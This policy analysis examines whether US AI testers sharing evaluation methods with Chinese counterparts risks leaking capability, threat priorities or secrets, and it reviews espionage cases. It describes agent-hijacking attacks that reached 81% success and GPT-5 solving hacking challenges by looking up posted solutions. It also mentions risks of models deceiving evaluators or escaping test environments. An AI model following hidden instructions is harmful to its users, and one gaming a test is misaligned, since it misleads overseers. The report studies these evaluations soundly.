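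The British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found that larger token budgets produced large gains in some fields. According to its paper *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. UK AISI also estimated that the length of cyber task the best models complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. More tokens did not help on HealthBench, a set of healthcare questions. UK AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, as it can by running code. If so, elicitation skill probably matters more for hacking than for advice about a laboratory procedure whose outcome the model cannot see.

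These gains took little skill. The related paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), describes its techniques as deliberately simple: much larger inference budgets, summaries of earlier text, and up to 999 chances to submit a new answer. The summariser was the default one in a free software package. A Chinese tester who heard about these techniques from a British colleague would learn to use more computing power, but would still need access to it.

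The best evidence for real expertise comes from joint work by the US and UK governments on agent hijacking, in which an AI agent follows an attacker's hidden instructions, for example in an email it is reading. CAISI staff and UK AISI testers wrote new attacks specifically for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%, on tasks that the team had not used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces.

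CAISI then tried five kinds of hijacking 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one in 25 would almost always succeed, so some of the hijacks must have failed far more consistently than others.

The 11% to 81% result measures how easily an attacker can take over a model, which is related to capability but not the same thing. It also doesn't show how much the partnership mattered, because CAISI did not report how well its staff would have done alone.

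The large gaps mostly appear when the weaker setup has an obvious handicap, such as a small budget or a memory that throws away the model's reasoning. Two competent setups usually score within 10 points of each other, with Starace's result for Opus the main exception. A competent Chinese team would therefore gain little from general advice, while a team making a basic error could gain a great deal, though often from something it could have read online. The hijacking attacks, however, beat a competent public baseline by 70 points, and one person can show another the text of an attack in seconds. They may also stop working when the developer updates the model.

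### When a test becomes training material

A test consists of tasks and a way to score the answers, and reinforcement learning needs the same two things. The model tries a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. RAND's worry about hacking tests is based on this mechanism, but RAND argued the point without measuring it.

The risk is real if a program can score the answers automatically, there are enough varied tasks to teach a general skill, and the recipient could not easily find similar tasks elsewhere. Hacking challenges meet the first condition because they usually ask the model to retrieve a hidden piece of text, which a program can check. They often don't meet the third. CAISI built one of its hardest cyber tests from 285 challenges on a platform developed by Arizona State University, and a developer could use the same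 platform to train a model to hack.

Few people can write open-ended questions about biology, and testers often score the answers against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. Anyone who read a rubric written by weapons specialists would gain specialist knowledge, even if nobody trained a model on the rubric.

A model trained on only a few hundred tasks may memorise the answers. Its score then rises without much new ability, which damages the test more than it helps the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the new name of the group of AI safety institutes mentioned earlier), recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this contamination. Published answers can spoil a test even without training. CAISI recorded three cases in which GPT-5, given internet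 access, solved a public hacking challenge by looking up a posted solution.

Contamination is hard to detect from scores alone. When CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the model scored 74% on a public set of software repair tasks and 44% on PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had a similar drop, from 73% to 41%. PortBench seems to be much harder for models of that class, so the drop is not good evidence that DeepSeek trained on the public tasks.

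These risks apply when testers hand over tasks, answers or rubrics. Discussing how many attempts to allow a model gives a developer nothing to train on. Even a joint test can use public tasks, as British, Singaporean and other testers did in an exercise on AI agents.

### How much is already public, or already in China

A Chinese tester can download much of what American testers use. Inspect, UK AISI's package for running evaluations, is open source. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with Inspect's basic agent, METR runs its own tests with Inspect, and the work on token budgets used its summariser. METR has also released its platform for running evaluations at very large scale, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), and at least one government unit uses it.

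Written advice is plentiful too. METR published guidelines for elicitation in March 2024, including how to practise on one set of tasks and measure on another. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* came with a checklist on designing prompts, building scaffolds and fixing serious failures. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft guide, published in January 2026, that draws on its work with leading American AI organisations. The international network built on that draft in its own guide for outside testers, which has a section on elicitation experiments. This weakens the objection considerably for general methods, because the advice is already available to China and the American government helped to publish it.

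CAISI's own results also raise doubts about how far ahead American testers are. CAISI wrote that its scores on the public software-repair test tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of its instructions, scaffold and token budget. On its cyber test, it gave models 1 million weighted tokens per task, while UK AISI found that about 8% of its own cyber tasks needed at least 10 million tokens. The comparison is loose because the token counts and tasks differ, and CAISI deliberately kept budgets equal to compare models fairly. Still, it would be odd to call these particular settings a closely guarded advantage.

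Chinese evaluators have shown they can test for a wide range of dangers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 tests covered seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. The third-quarter 2025 report from Concordia AI's monitoring platform covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, it tracked cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

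It is much less clear how well Chinese evaluators elicit capabilities. The Shanghai laboratory found that none of the recent models it tested had crossed the red lines at which it would want a developer to suspend work. Skilled testers would have found the same thing if the models were safe, but weak elicitation also produces reassuring results.

The best check would be a joint American–Chinese test on a downloadable model, but no such test between government-backed testers seems to be public. In the closest test, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on graduate-level science questions. That result is evidence about a Chinese developer rather than the institutes, and multiple-choice questions need far less elicitation than hacking tasks.

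CAISI could do part of this without a meeting. It could take a Chinese institute's published score for an open model, run the same public tasks with its own methods, and compare the results. If the scores were close, there would be little general skill to lose. If CAISI's score were 30 points higher, the objection would look much stronger, but so would one argument for the exchange, because a tester who underestimates models by 30 points is likely to call dangerous ones safe.

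### What remains private, and what conversation could pass on

Chinese testers still can't get some material from public sources. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes UK AISI's cyber tasks as a private suite, and CAISI keeps PortBench private. CAISI's article on hijacking gives success rates but not the text of the new attacks. UK AISI researchers share failed experiments internally so that colleagues don't repeat them, and seeing those experiments would save other countries' testers time too.

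Developers also tell testers about elicitation in private, and METR relied partly on such information from OpenAI when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's GPT-4 experiment and the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that developers know a lot about getting the best from their own models. If American companies share this knowledge with CAISI under their voluntary agreements, it may be the most valuable elicitation knowledge a CAISI tester brings to a meeting. Because disclosing it would break a company's confidence, a rule against discussing it is easier to write than a rule against discussing elicitation in general.

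These experiments varied code, budgets and training and measured the effect on the model, but none varied what testers learned from one another. UK AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and leaves some of its more intuitive parts to working norms among its staff. An objector could reasonably say that a Chinese visitor would come for this unwritten part. But UK AISI also says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. METR compared two of its generic scaffolds, and in preliminary results Opus 4.5 did better with one and GPT-5 with the other, so even a tester who shared everything she knew about one model might mislead someone working on another.

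Conversation is probably a good way to pass on tips. "Keep the model's reasoning between moves" is easy to say, and it improved results on ARC-AGI-3 a lot. Conversation is probably a worse way to teach someone to find the next tip. OpenAI's staff noticed the memory problem by reading through the model's attempts at the games, and METR's researcher read transcripts to separate real failures from faults in the scoring software. People learn this skill mostly by practicing it, which is another reason a joint test carries more risk than a talk. Testers from several countries, including UK AISI, ran agent tests together and reported that small changes in method can make a large difference to results. They could see such differences because they were comparing runs in detail.

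Friendly institutes could settle some of this with an experiment. Ten teams of similar ability would get the same published guides, and five of them would also spend two days with experienced testers. Every team would then test the same model on the same tasks. If scores varied between teams by about 10 points for other reasons, the trial would reliably detect only differences of roughly 20 points or more. It could detect the gain from fixing a basic error, but would probably miss the smaller gains that separate competent teams.

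## What test plans reveal about American threat priorities

American testers could reveal what their government fears even if they kept every elicitation method secret. The time their agenda gives each subject is one clue, and the score at which they would raise the alarm is another. If they would raise it once a model solved 20% of a set of hacking tasks, they have shown that Washington considers even an unreliable hacking tool dangerous.

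Refusing to answer can be as informative as answering. Suppose that growing a certain pathogen takes eight steps, and a visitor wants to know which one American specialists see as the main obstacle for an attacker. He initially gives each step a 12.5% chance. He asks about one of them, and his host declines to discuss it. If she would refuse 90% of the time when the step is the main obstacle, and 10% of the time otherwise (perhaps because nobody in the room knows the subject), the chance that he has found it rises to 56%. He then sees that her agency is advertising for specialists in that step, which he thinks is three times as likely if the step is the main obstacle. The adverts alone would have raised the chance to 30%, but together with the refusal they raise it to 79%.

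American officials and judges use the term "mosaic argument" for the idea that separately harmless items can reveal a secret when combined. The Supreme Court accepted a version of it in 1985, when it let the CIA withhold the names of researchers who had worked on one of the agency's old programmes. The 2009 executive order on classified information also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that none reveals alone.

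The argument is sound but easy to abuse. The legal scholar David Pozen accepted the basic idea in 2005 but complained that agencies applied it in ways nobody could disprove. Someone who objects to a meeting on these grounds never has to say what the information shared there would reveal when combined with other information. Checking how much of that information is already public is a partial safeguard.

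### What anyone can already read

A test plan contains information at five levels: the field, such as biology; the scenario, such as a novice trying to grow a pathogen; the threshold at which testers become alarmed; the individual test items; and the failures testers found in particular models.

A visitor would learn nothing new from hearing that CAISI tests for biological risks, because the US government has already made its fields of concern public. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a web page under the new name that CAISI took in 2026, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and backdoors in foreign models as examples of the risks the agency tests for. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also named radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

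The threat scenarios behind US tests are public in outline. The Action Plan called for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, so the government clearly has in mind an attacker who orders part of a pathogen from a company. American developers publish more detail. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety document published with the model in May 2025, describes a trial in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who could use the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. The government is also standardising this kind of trial in public. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model, and is open for comment until February.

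Thresholds are partly public. Anthropic said that the 2.5-fold gain was close enough to its danger level that it could not rule out having reached it. OpenAI's published framework rates a model "High" for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Google DeepMind publishes similar levels, and *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that the company was adding new areas of risk. The government's thresholds might be stricter or looser than these companies'. CAISI's reports compare a model with its rivals and do not give a score at which the agency would become alarmed.

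Test items vary. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, identifies which of its security tests are public:

| Test | What it covers | Items public? |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser | Yes |
| CTF-Archive | 285 hacking challenges | Yes |
| HijackEval | Resisting hidden instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents | No |
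| Cyber safeguards | Refusing 30 malicious requests, including requests for help with sabotage and evading defences | No |
| Biology safeguards | Refusing "select sensitive biological queries" | No |

CAISI gives the number of cyber requests and the activities they cover, but gives neither for biology. A reader might infer, probably correctly, that the biology questions are more sensitive, but still can't tell what they are about.

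A test can also be private for reasons unrelated to threat priorities. For example, Scale AI developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, with CAISI and keeps the questions private because developers could otherwise train on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* lists some of the test's subjects, including molecular design and synthesis procedures, and reports that the best models get about 67% right. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a test is private to conceal a threat priority or to prevent cheating, so secrecy is weaker evidence of threat priorities than it may seem.

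CAISI publishes failures in some detail when the model is Chinese. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten tasks that asked it to build a working software attack, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI tested those American models too, but it publishes little of its work. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to the Miami Herald, and has published reports on only a few. Disclosing failures also does the most direct harm, because an adversary can exploit an unfixed failure in an American model immediately, while knowing the test priorities only helps an adversary decide where to look.

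### What the government keeps secret

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created the main secret test. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' advanced cyber abilities. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", with the NSA's director making the decision. Agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

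The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not say whether the threshold or the names of covered models are also secret, and it gives no reason for the secrecy. Asia Society attributed it to concern that publishing thresholds could reveal sensitive information about American offensive and defensive cyber operations. The AI policy specialist Hickok (2026) wrote in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Both explanations are plausible. If a test task relied on a software flaw that the NSA had found and kept to itself, anyone who read the task would learn about the flaw.

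Even a secret threshold could be inferred from the models it covers. Suppose it became known that the NSA had designated Anthropic's Mythos Preview as a covered model but not OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 41%, so a reader might place the threshold somewhere between them. That inference would be shaky, because GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on the CTF-Archive challenges, 71% to 66%. But each further designation that became known would narrow the range, as mosaic theory predicts.

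Secrecy also has drawbacks for Americans. Hickok objected that many security professionals at companies running critical infrastructure will not know what the government is testing for, and that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. The government has withheld its voluntary testing framework as well as the benchmark. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it as of 10 September.

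What happened to CAISI's own reports is less clear. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a 9 June Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) then asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. Budd, a North Carolina Republican, argued that openness helps American researchers and that CAISI's reports warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. CAISI released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, but in November Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described the agency as having stopped publishing its research. About two weeks later, NIST issued the draft guide on uplift.

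The pause was therefore only partial. It may have applied mainly to reviews of American models, which would fit what CAISI has published since, but no official seems to have confirmed this. Journalists also did not report that the government feared Chinese readers. The pause is weak evidence that Washington considers evaluation results a counterintelligence problem, since it could equally reflect a dispute over which agency should speak for the government.

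Testing AI models for nuclear risks is the clearest case of secrecy with a stated rationale. According to Asia Society, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. The secrecy covers the questions as much as the answers, because a weapons designer who asks a model about a particular dimension or material reveals that it matters. The Energy Department's staff also follow a "no comment" rule about published claims that touch on classified matters. In the pathogen example, a host who refused half of all harmless questions would have raised the visitor's estimate only to 20%, and one who refused every question would have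 left it unchanged.

Some of this work is public. Asia Society reported that Anthropic and the government jointly built nuclear classifiers, filters that detect worrying questions, and that other developers are receiving the method. Without any meeting, anyone with an account could in principle send a filtered chatbot hundreds of questions and note which ones it blocks. The results would be imprecise because the filter probably blocks far more than the sensitive questions.

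### China's published list

Washington can learn about Beijing's priorities in much the same way. In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released the third version of its AI safety framework. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), research institutes and companies helped write it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is about 130 pages long, including a full English version, so the committee presumably wants foreigners to read it.

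The framework divides risks into those inherent in AI systems, those that come from using them, and wider effects on society. Its preface warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and that self-improving models might escape human control. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that the framework also lists the risks of models deceiving their evaluators and breaking out of test environments. He stressed that it is guidance, not binding law.

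Some entries would surprise an American tester. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, an article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, notes that clause 2.1.4(c) counts supply-chain cuts caused by other countries' export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI. An American delegation that had read the clause would be prepared if its hosts raised chip controls in a session on safety.

Successive versions of a document reveal more than any single version. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* notes that the 2024 version already included a future in which AI acquires resources and replicates itself, and that the 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence. American analysts read these documents for this purpose. The Carnegie Endowment, for example, treated the 2025 version as a guide to how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

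The 2026 framework covers self-improving models, cultural diversity and carbon targets without ranking them, so a reader can't tell which would get the most testing time. A narrower statement can be more revealing because it identifies a specific threat. On 13 September, the day before the framework came out, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, might seriously endanger the computer systems his country most depends on, The Straits Times reported.

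### What could still slip out in a meeting

Because so much is already published, a careful evaluator would mostly reveal which subjects interest her and details that aren't in print. She might ask three follow-up questions about one Chinese test and none about the others. She might correct a visitor who guesses her threshold too high, or describe a failure in an American model that its developer has not yet fixed. Agreeing on topics in advance would limit what she says, but the visitors would still see which topics her side had removed. If she has worked with the NSA's testers, the visitors could also infer some of what the classified benchmark contains from her interest in a subject, even if she has never mentioned the benchmark.

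How sensitive a test plan is depends on the field. Asia Society thought that nuclear, biological and chemical risks might be the easiest early subjects for technical exchange, because neither government wants third parties to gain such abilities. In hacking, each government is also a likely target of the other, so knowing what American testers cannot yet detect would be useful to China.

Official documents can show what Beijing could already know, but not what its analysts have worked out or what they would do with one more piece of information. If Chinese testers learned which step in growing a pathogen worries Washington most, they might add it to their own tests, and the change might show up in a later report from a Chinese institute. There would probably be no published evidence of someone passing the same fact to a weapons programme.

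## Court cases and intelligence allegations involving AI and technical exchanges

The fear that Chinese intelligence officers would use technical meetings to approach foreign specialists has one well-documented precedent, involving jet engines, not AI. Xu Yanjun was an officer of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, and an American jury convicted him of espionage offences in November 2021. The fullest account of his methods is *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (2024), in which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict.

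### Xu Yanjun and the invited talks

Xu joined the MSS in 2003 and became a deputy division director in Jiangsu province, responsible for obtaining foreign aviation technology. Between 2013 and 2018, he and his colleagues invited and paid aviation experts from abroad to give talks in China. He generally chose people with connections to China. He worked with people at state-owned aviation companies or the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and often introduced himself as Qu Hui, a director of the provincial science association.

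Chinese engineers met Xu before a visit to learn which technology he wanted. They talked to the guest during the visit, and afterwards helped Xu judge what the information was worth and what to ask next. This is relevant to AI evaluators because the guest was speaking to real engineers, some of whom were also working for an intelligence officer.

In March 2017, David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation who specialised in composite fan blades, received a LinkedIn message from a man who said he ran a university's international exchange office. Zheng agreed to give a talk in May, during a family visit to China. He warned that he could not share GE's proprietary information, but he did not tell GE about the invitation. Before leaving, he downloaded five export-controlled GE training files to his own computer without permission.

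In China, his contact introduced him to "Qu Hui". After the talk, the contact gave Zheng $3,500 for his travel and the presentation. Zheng understood that the money had come from Qu Hui. A few days later Zheng flew home, and Xu told him he was welcome to return for more talks.

The FBI had begun looking into the trip, and in November 2017 its agents interviewed Zheng. He agreed to cooperate and later signed a non-prosecution agreement. At the FBI's direction, he told Xu that he was interested in another exchange, but that GE was sending him to Europe in the spring. About a year after Zheng was invited to lecture, Xu asked him to bring his work computer and to copy its files to a portable drive before he travelled.

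Belgian police arrested Xu and a colleague in April 2018. Xu was carrying blank memory cards and $7,000 in envelopes. The two men's phones contained photographs of Zheng, his family, and a handwritten note with detailed questions about GE's fan blades. Belgium extradited Xu, who became the first Chinese intelligence officer to stand trial in the United States after an extradition, according to the Justice Department's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*.

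A judge sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison. The judge put the loss Xu had intended to cause at about $50 million, assuming a Chinese engine would have taken 1% of GE's business for one year. GE's actual loss was probably far less, because the FBI controlled Zheng's side of the conversation from late 2017. The appeals court upheld the sentence in August 2024, but Xu served about a third of it. President Biden granted him clemency that November, and he went home in a prisoner exchange that freed three Americans.

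James Olson, a former CIA counterintelligence chief, testified that Xu's handling of Zheng fitted the "recruitment cycle", the steps by which every intelligence service finds and develops sources. He also testified that the MSS uses expert exchanges for this purpose. This supports the talent-spotting objection, with two qualifications. Zheng travelled alone and hid the invitation from his employer, whereas an official delegation's employers would know who was going and why. Xu's side also found Zheng online, so they did not need a meeting to identify him. The talk gave Xu a respectable reason to meet Zheng, pay him and ask for more. An AI evaluator might be most vulnerable to recruitment some months after an official exchange, if a professor from the Chinese delegation invites her to give a paid lecture.

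A related case shows how easily an intelligence service can collect names. Ji Chaoqun came to Chicago as an engineering student in 2013 and later joined the US Army. Xu's provincial branch of the MSS had asked him for biographical information on engineers and scientists it might recruit, and the FBI said he supplied background reports on eight people, bought from commercial websites. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as a Chinese agent, and he was sentenced to eight years in prison. He returned to China in the same prisoner exchange as Xu.

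### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-known AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, and it does not involve a technical exchange. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the infrastructure of its AI data centres. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported that he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. According to the indictment, he pasted the material into a note-taking app on his company laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid detection.

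The files described Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. By June 2022, Ding was discussing a post as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own company. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that while Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google badge to make him appear to be in the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer.

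One of Ding's lawyers told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

A grand jury charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of theft, and prosecutors expanded the case in 2025 to seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To prove economic espionage, they had to show that he knew or intended that his theft would benefit a foreign government. The jury found him guilty on all 14 counts in January 2026, and an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

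On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts for lack of evidence and let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria asked what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, when he was copying the files. One of the prosecutors' more striking exhibits, Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, dated from late 2023, months after the copying stopped. In it, he promised to help China match international levels of computing infrastructure.

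On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervision. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too light for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding must also pay Google more than $189,000. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

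An employee with legitimate access took the information out of Google over the internet. A CAISI tester who holds American companies' confidential information could do the same whether or not CAISI meets its Chinese counterparts. An exchange would add to the risk if it brought the tester an offer that he would not otherwise have received, but the start-up found Ding without such an exchange.

### Other AI and chip cases

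Xiaolang Zhang, an engineer on Apple's self-driving car project, took circuit boards from a laboratory and copied design files to his wife's laptop after deciding to join the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. The FBI arrested him at San Jose airport in 2018 as he was leaving for China. He pleaded guilty in 2022 and received 120 days in prison.

The largest chip case involved memory designs from the American company Micron. Engineers who left its Taiwanese subsidiary took the designs to UMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that was developing memory chips with Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed company. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. A judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024 after a trial. As in Ding's case, prosecutors could show that somebody had taken the secrets but could not prove their case against the party closer to the Chinese state.

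Other cases involve AI hardware. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling after he and his company used false paperwork to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia AI chips. Cases like his matter for export controls but are little evidence of what scientists would learn in a meeting.

### The accusation that Chinese firms copied American models

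On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Their joint notice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the advisory, the companies had drawn billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and this was central to how they built their own models.

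American developers sell access to their models but do not offer it in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers known as "transfer stations", bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams, and spread their requests over many providers. None of this required breaking into a network. The agencies acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate technique in itself, but objected that the companies had evaded restrictions and broken terms of use.

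The advisory is a considered statement by agencies with access to secret intelligence, but it is still an accusation, and Bénin Web TV (2026) noted that no court had established its claims. The agencies wrote that the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is weaker than saying that Beijing ordered them.

Some of the advisory's details are also inconsistent. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, after the original R1, which came out in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but then the advisory's dates are wrong. This does not refute the broader accusation. Anthropic had separately accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in February of using about 24,000 fraudulent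 accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bénin Web TV. Anthropic can see its own account records, but it also competes with the companies it accused.

RTTNews' *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms On Theft Of American AI Capabilities* (2026) reported that China called the agencies' allegations "groundless", attributed its progress to technological self-reliance and accused Washington of smearing Chinese companies. Twelve days after the advisory, Bessent nonetheless announced that the two governments had established their AI dialogue. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group suggested in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that future meetings could take up distillation.

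If the accusation is right, Chinese companies may have less to learn about capability elicitation than objectors assume. The agencies wrote that the companies got models to output their hidden reasoning and ran quality checks to detect when an American developer was deliberately giving them worse answers. Both take considerable skill at eliciting information from models. But querying a model does not reveal CAISI's private tests or the confidential advice that developers give CAISI.

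### The allegations about Nvidia's former chief executive

In autumn 2026, unnamed people briefed on US intelligence alleged that Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, had worked for the MSS, with instructions to gather information on Nvidia's chips and help Beijing obtain them. Hindustan Times, citing The New York Times, reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had acknowledged a personal relationship with her. House committee chairmen are investigating whether she gained access to privileged information. Jensen Huang answered lawmakers' questions behind closed doors on 1 December and denied giving her any confidential information, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Showed 'Disregard' for National Security, Endangered US AI Lead*. Nvidia and Megaspeed deny wrongdoing. No court has found that she worked for Chinese intelligence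 or that anyone passed on secrets, and none of the allegations involves an exchange between AI evaluators.

### The China Initiative, 2018 to 2022

The Justice Department once prioritized cases like these through the China Initiative, which Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade-secret theft. The department counted Xu's prosecution among its successes. It never published a definition of what belonged to the initiative or a full list of cases, so the best count comes from a database that MIT Technology Review journalists built from court records in 2021.

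Of the 77 cases identified, only 19 (25%) included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers both trade-secret theft and economic espionage. Another 23 (30%) concerned research integrity, mostly scientists' failure to disclose a Chinese position or Chinese funding on a form. The rest involved other offences, such as export violations and hacking. Disclosure cases rose from none in 2018 to 16 of the 31 new cases in 2020.

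About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. That figure understates how often prosecutors won at trial, because many cases were unfinished and a number of defendants, especially accused hackers, were in China and may never appear in court. But the disclosure cases went badly for the department:

- Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2022, a year after charging him.
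- The trial of Anming Hu, a University of Tennessee engineer, ended with a hung jury, and the judge then acquitted him.
- A jury convicted Franklin Tao, a University of Kansas chemist, on four counts. The trial judge threw out three of them, and an appeals court reversed the last in 2024.
- Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, was the main exception. A jury found that he had lied about his part in a Chinese talent programme and had failed to report income from China. His sentence was two days in prison, which he had already served, and six months of home confinement.

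None of the scientists in these four cases was charged with stealing or passing on secrets. Failing to disclose a Chinese post can conceal a serious conflict of interest, but it is poor evidence that information leaked.

Critics said that the initiative had shifted from prosecuting spying to prosecuting paperwork violations, and that it scared scientists away from legitimate work with China. They also said that it singled out people of Chinese descent, who made up 130 of the 148 individuals in the database. Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's National Security Division, ended the initiative in February 2022. He said he had found no sign that bias had influenced prosecutors' decisions, and that their national security concerns were genuine. But he accepted that grouping the cases under one label had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people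 with ties to China. He said the department would continue to pursue Chinese espionage, but his division would supervise research-integrity cases more closely and consider civil or administrative penalties instead of criminal charges.

Some lawmakers thought ending the initiative was a mistake. The House voted in September 2024 to create a similar programme, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

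The total number of "China Initiative cases" is weak evidence of how much technology was stolen, because about three-quarters of them did not include a charge of stealing trade secrets. The initiative's record also does not show how much Chinese spying there was, since cases over disclosure failures could collapse while officers like Xu were still at work.

### The cases by route

The table below sorts the decided cases and adds that of Chenguang Gong, an engineer in southern California. He pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft after transferring more than 3,600 files from his employer, according to the Justice Department. The stolen technology was for detecting missiles, not for AI.

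| Route | Case | What was taken or sought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Ding, Google | Files on AI chips and data centres | Theft convictions stand, espionage counts overturned, appeal pending |
| Employee | Zhang, Apple | Self-driving car designs and circuit boards | Guilty plea, 120 days |
| Employee | Engineers who left Micron's subsidiary for UMC | Memory-chip designs | UMC pleaded guilty, Fujian Jinhua acquitted |
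| Employee | Gong, defence engineer | Missile-detection files | Guilty plea, 46 months |
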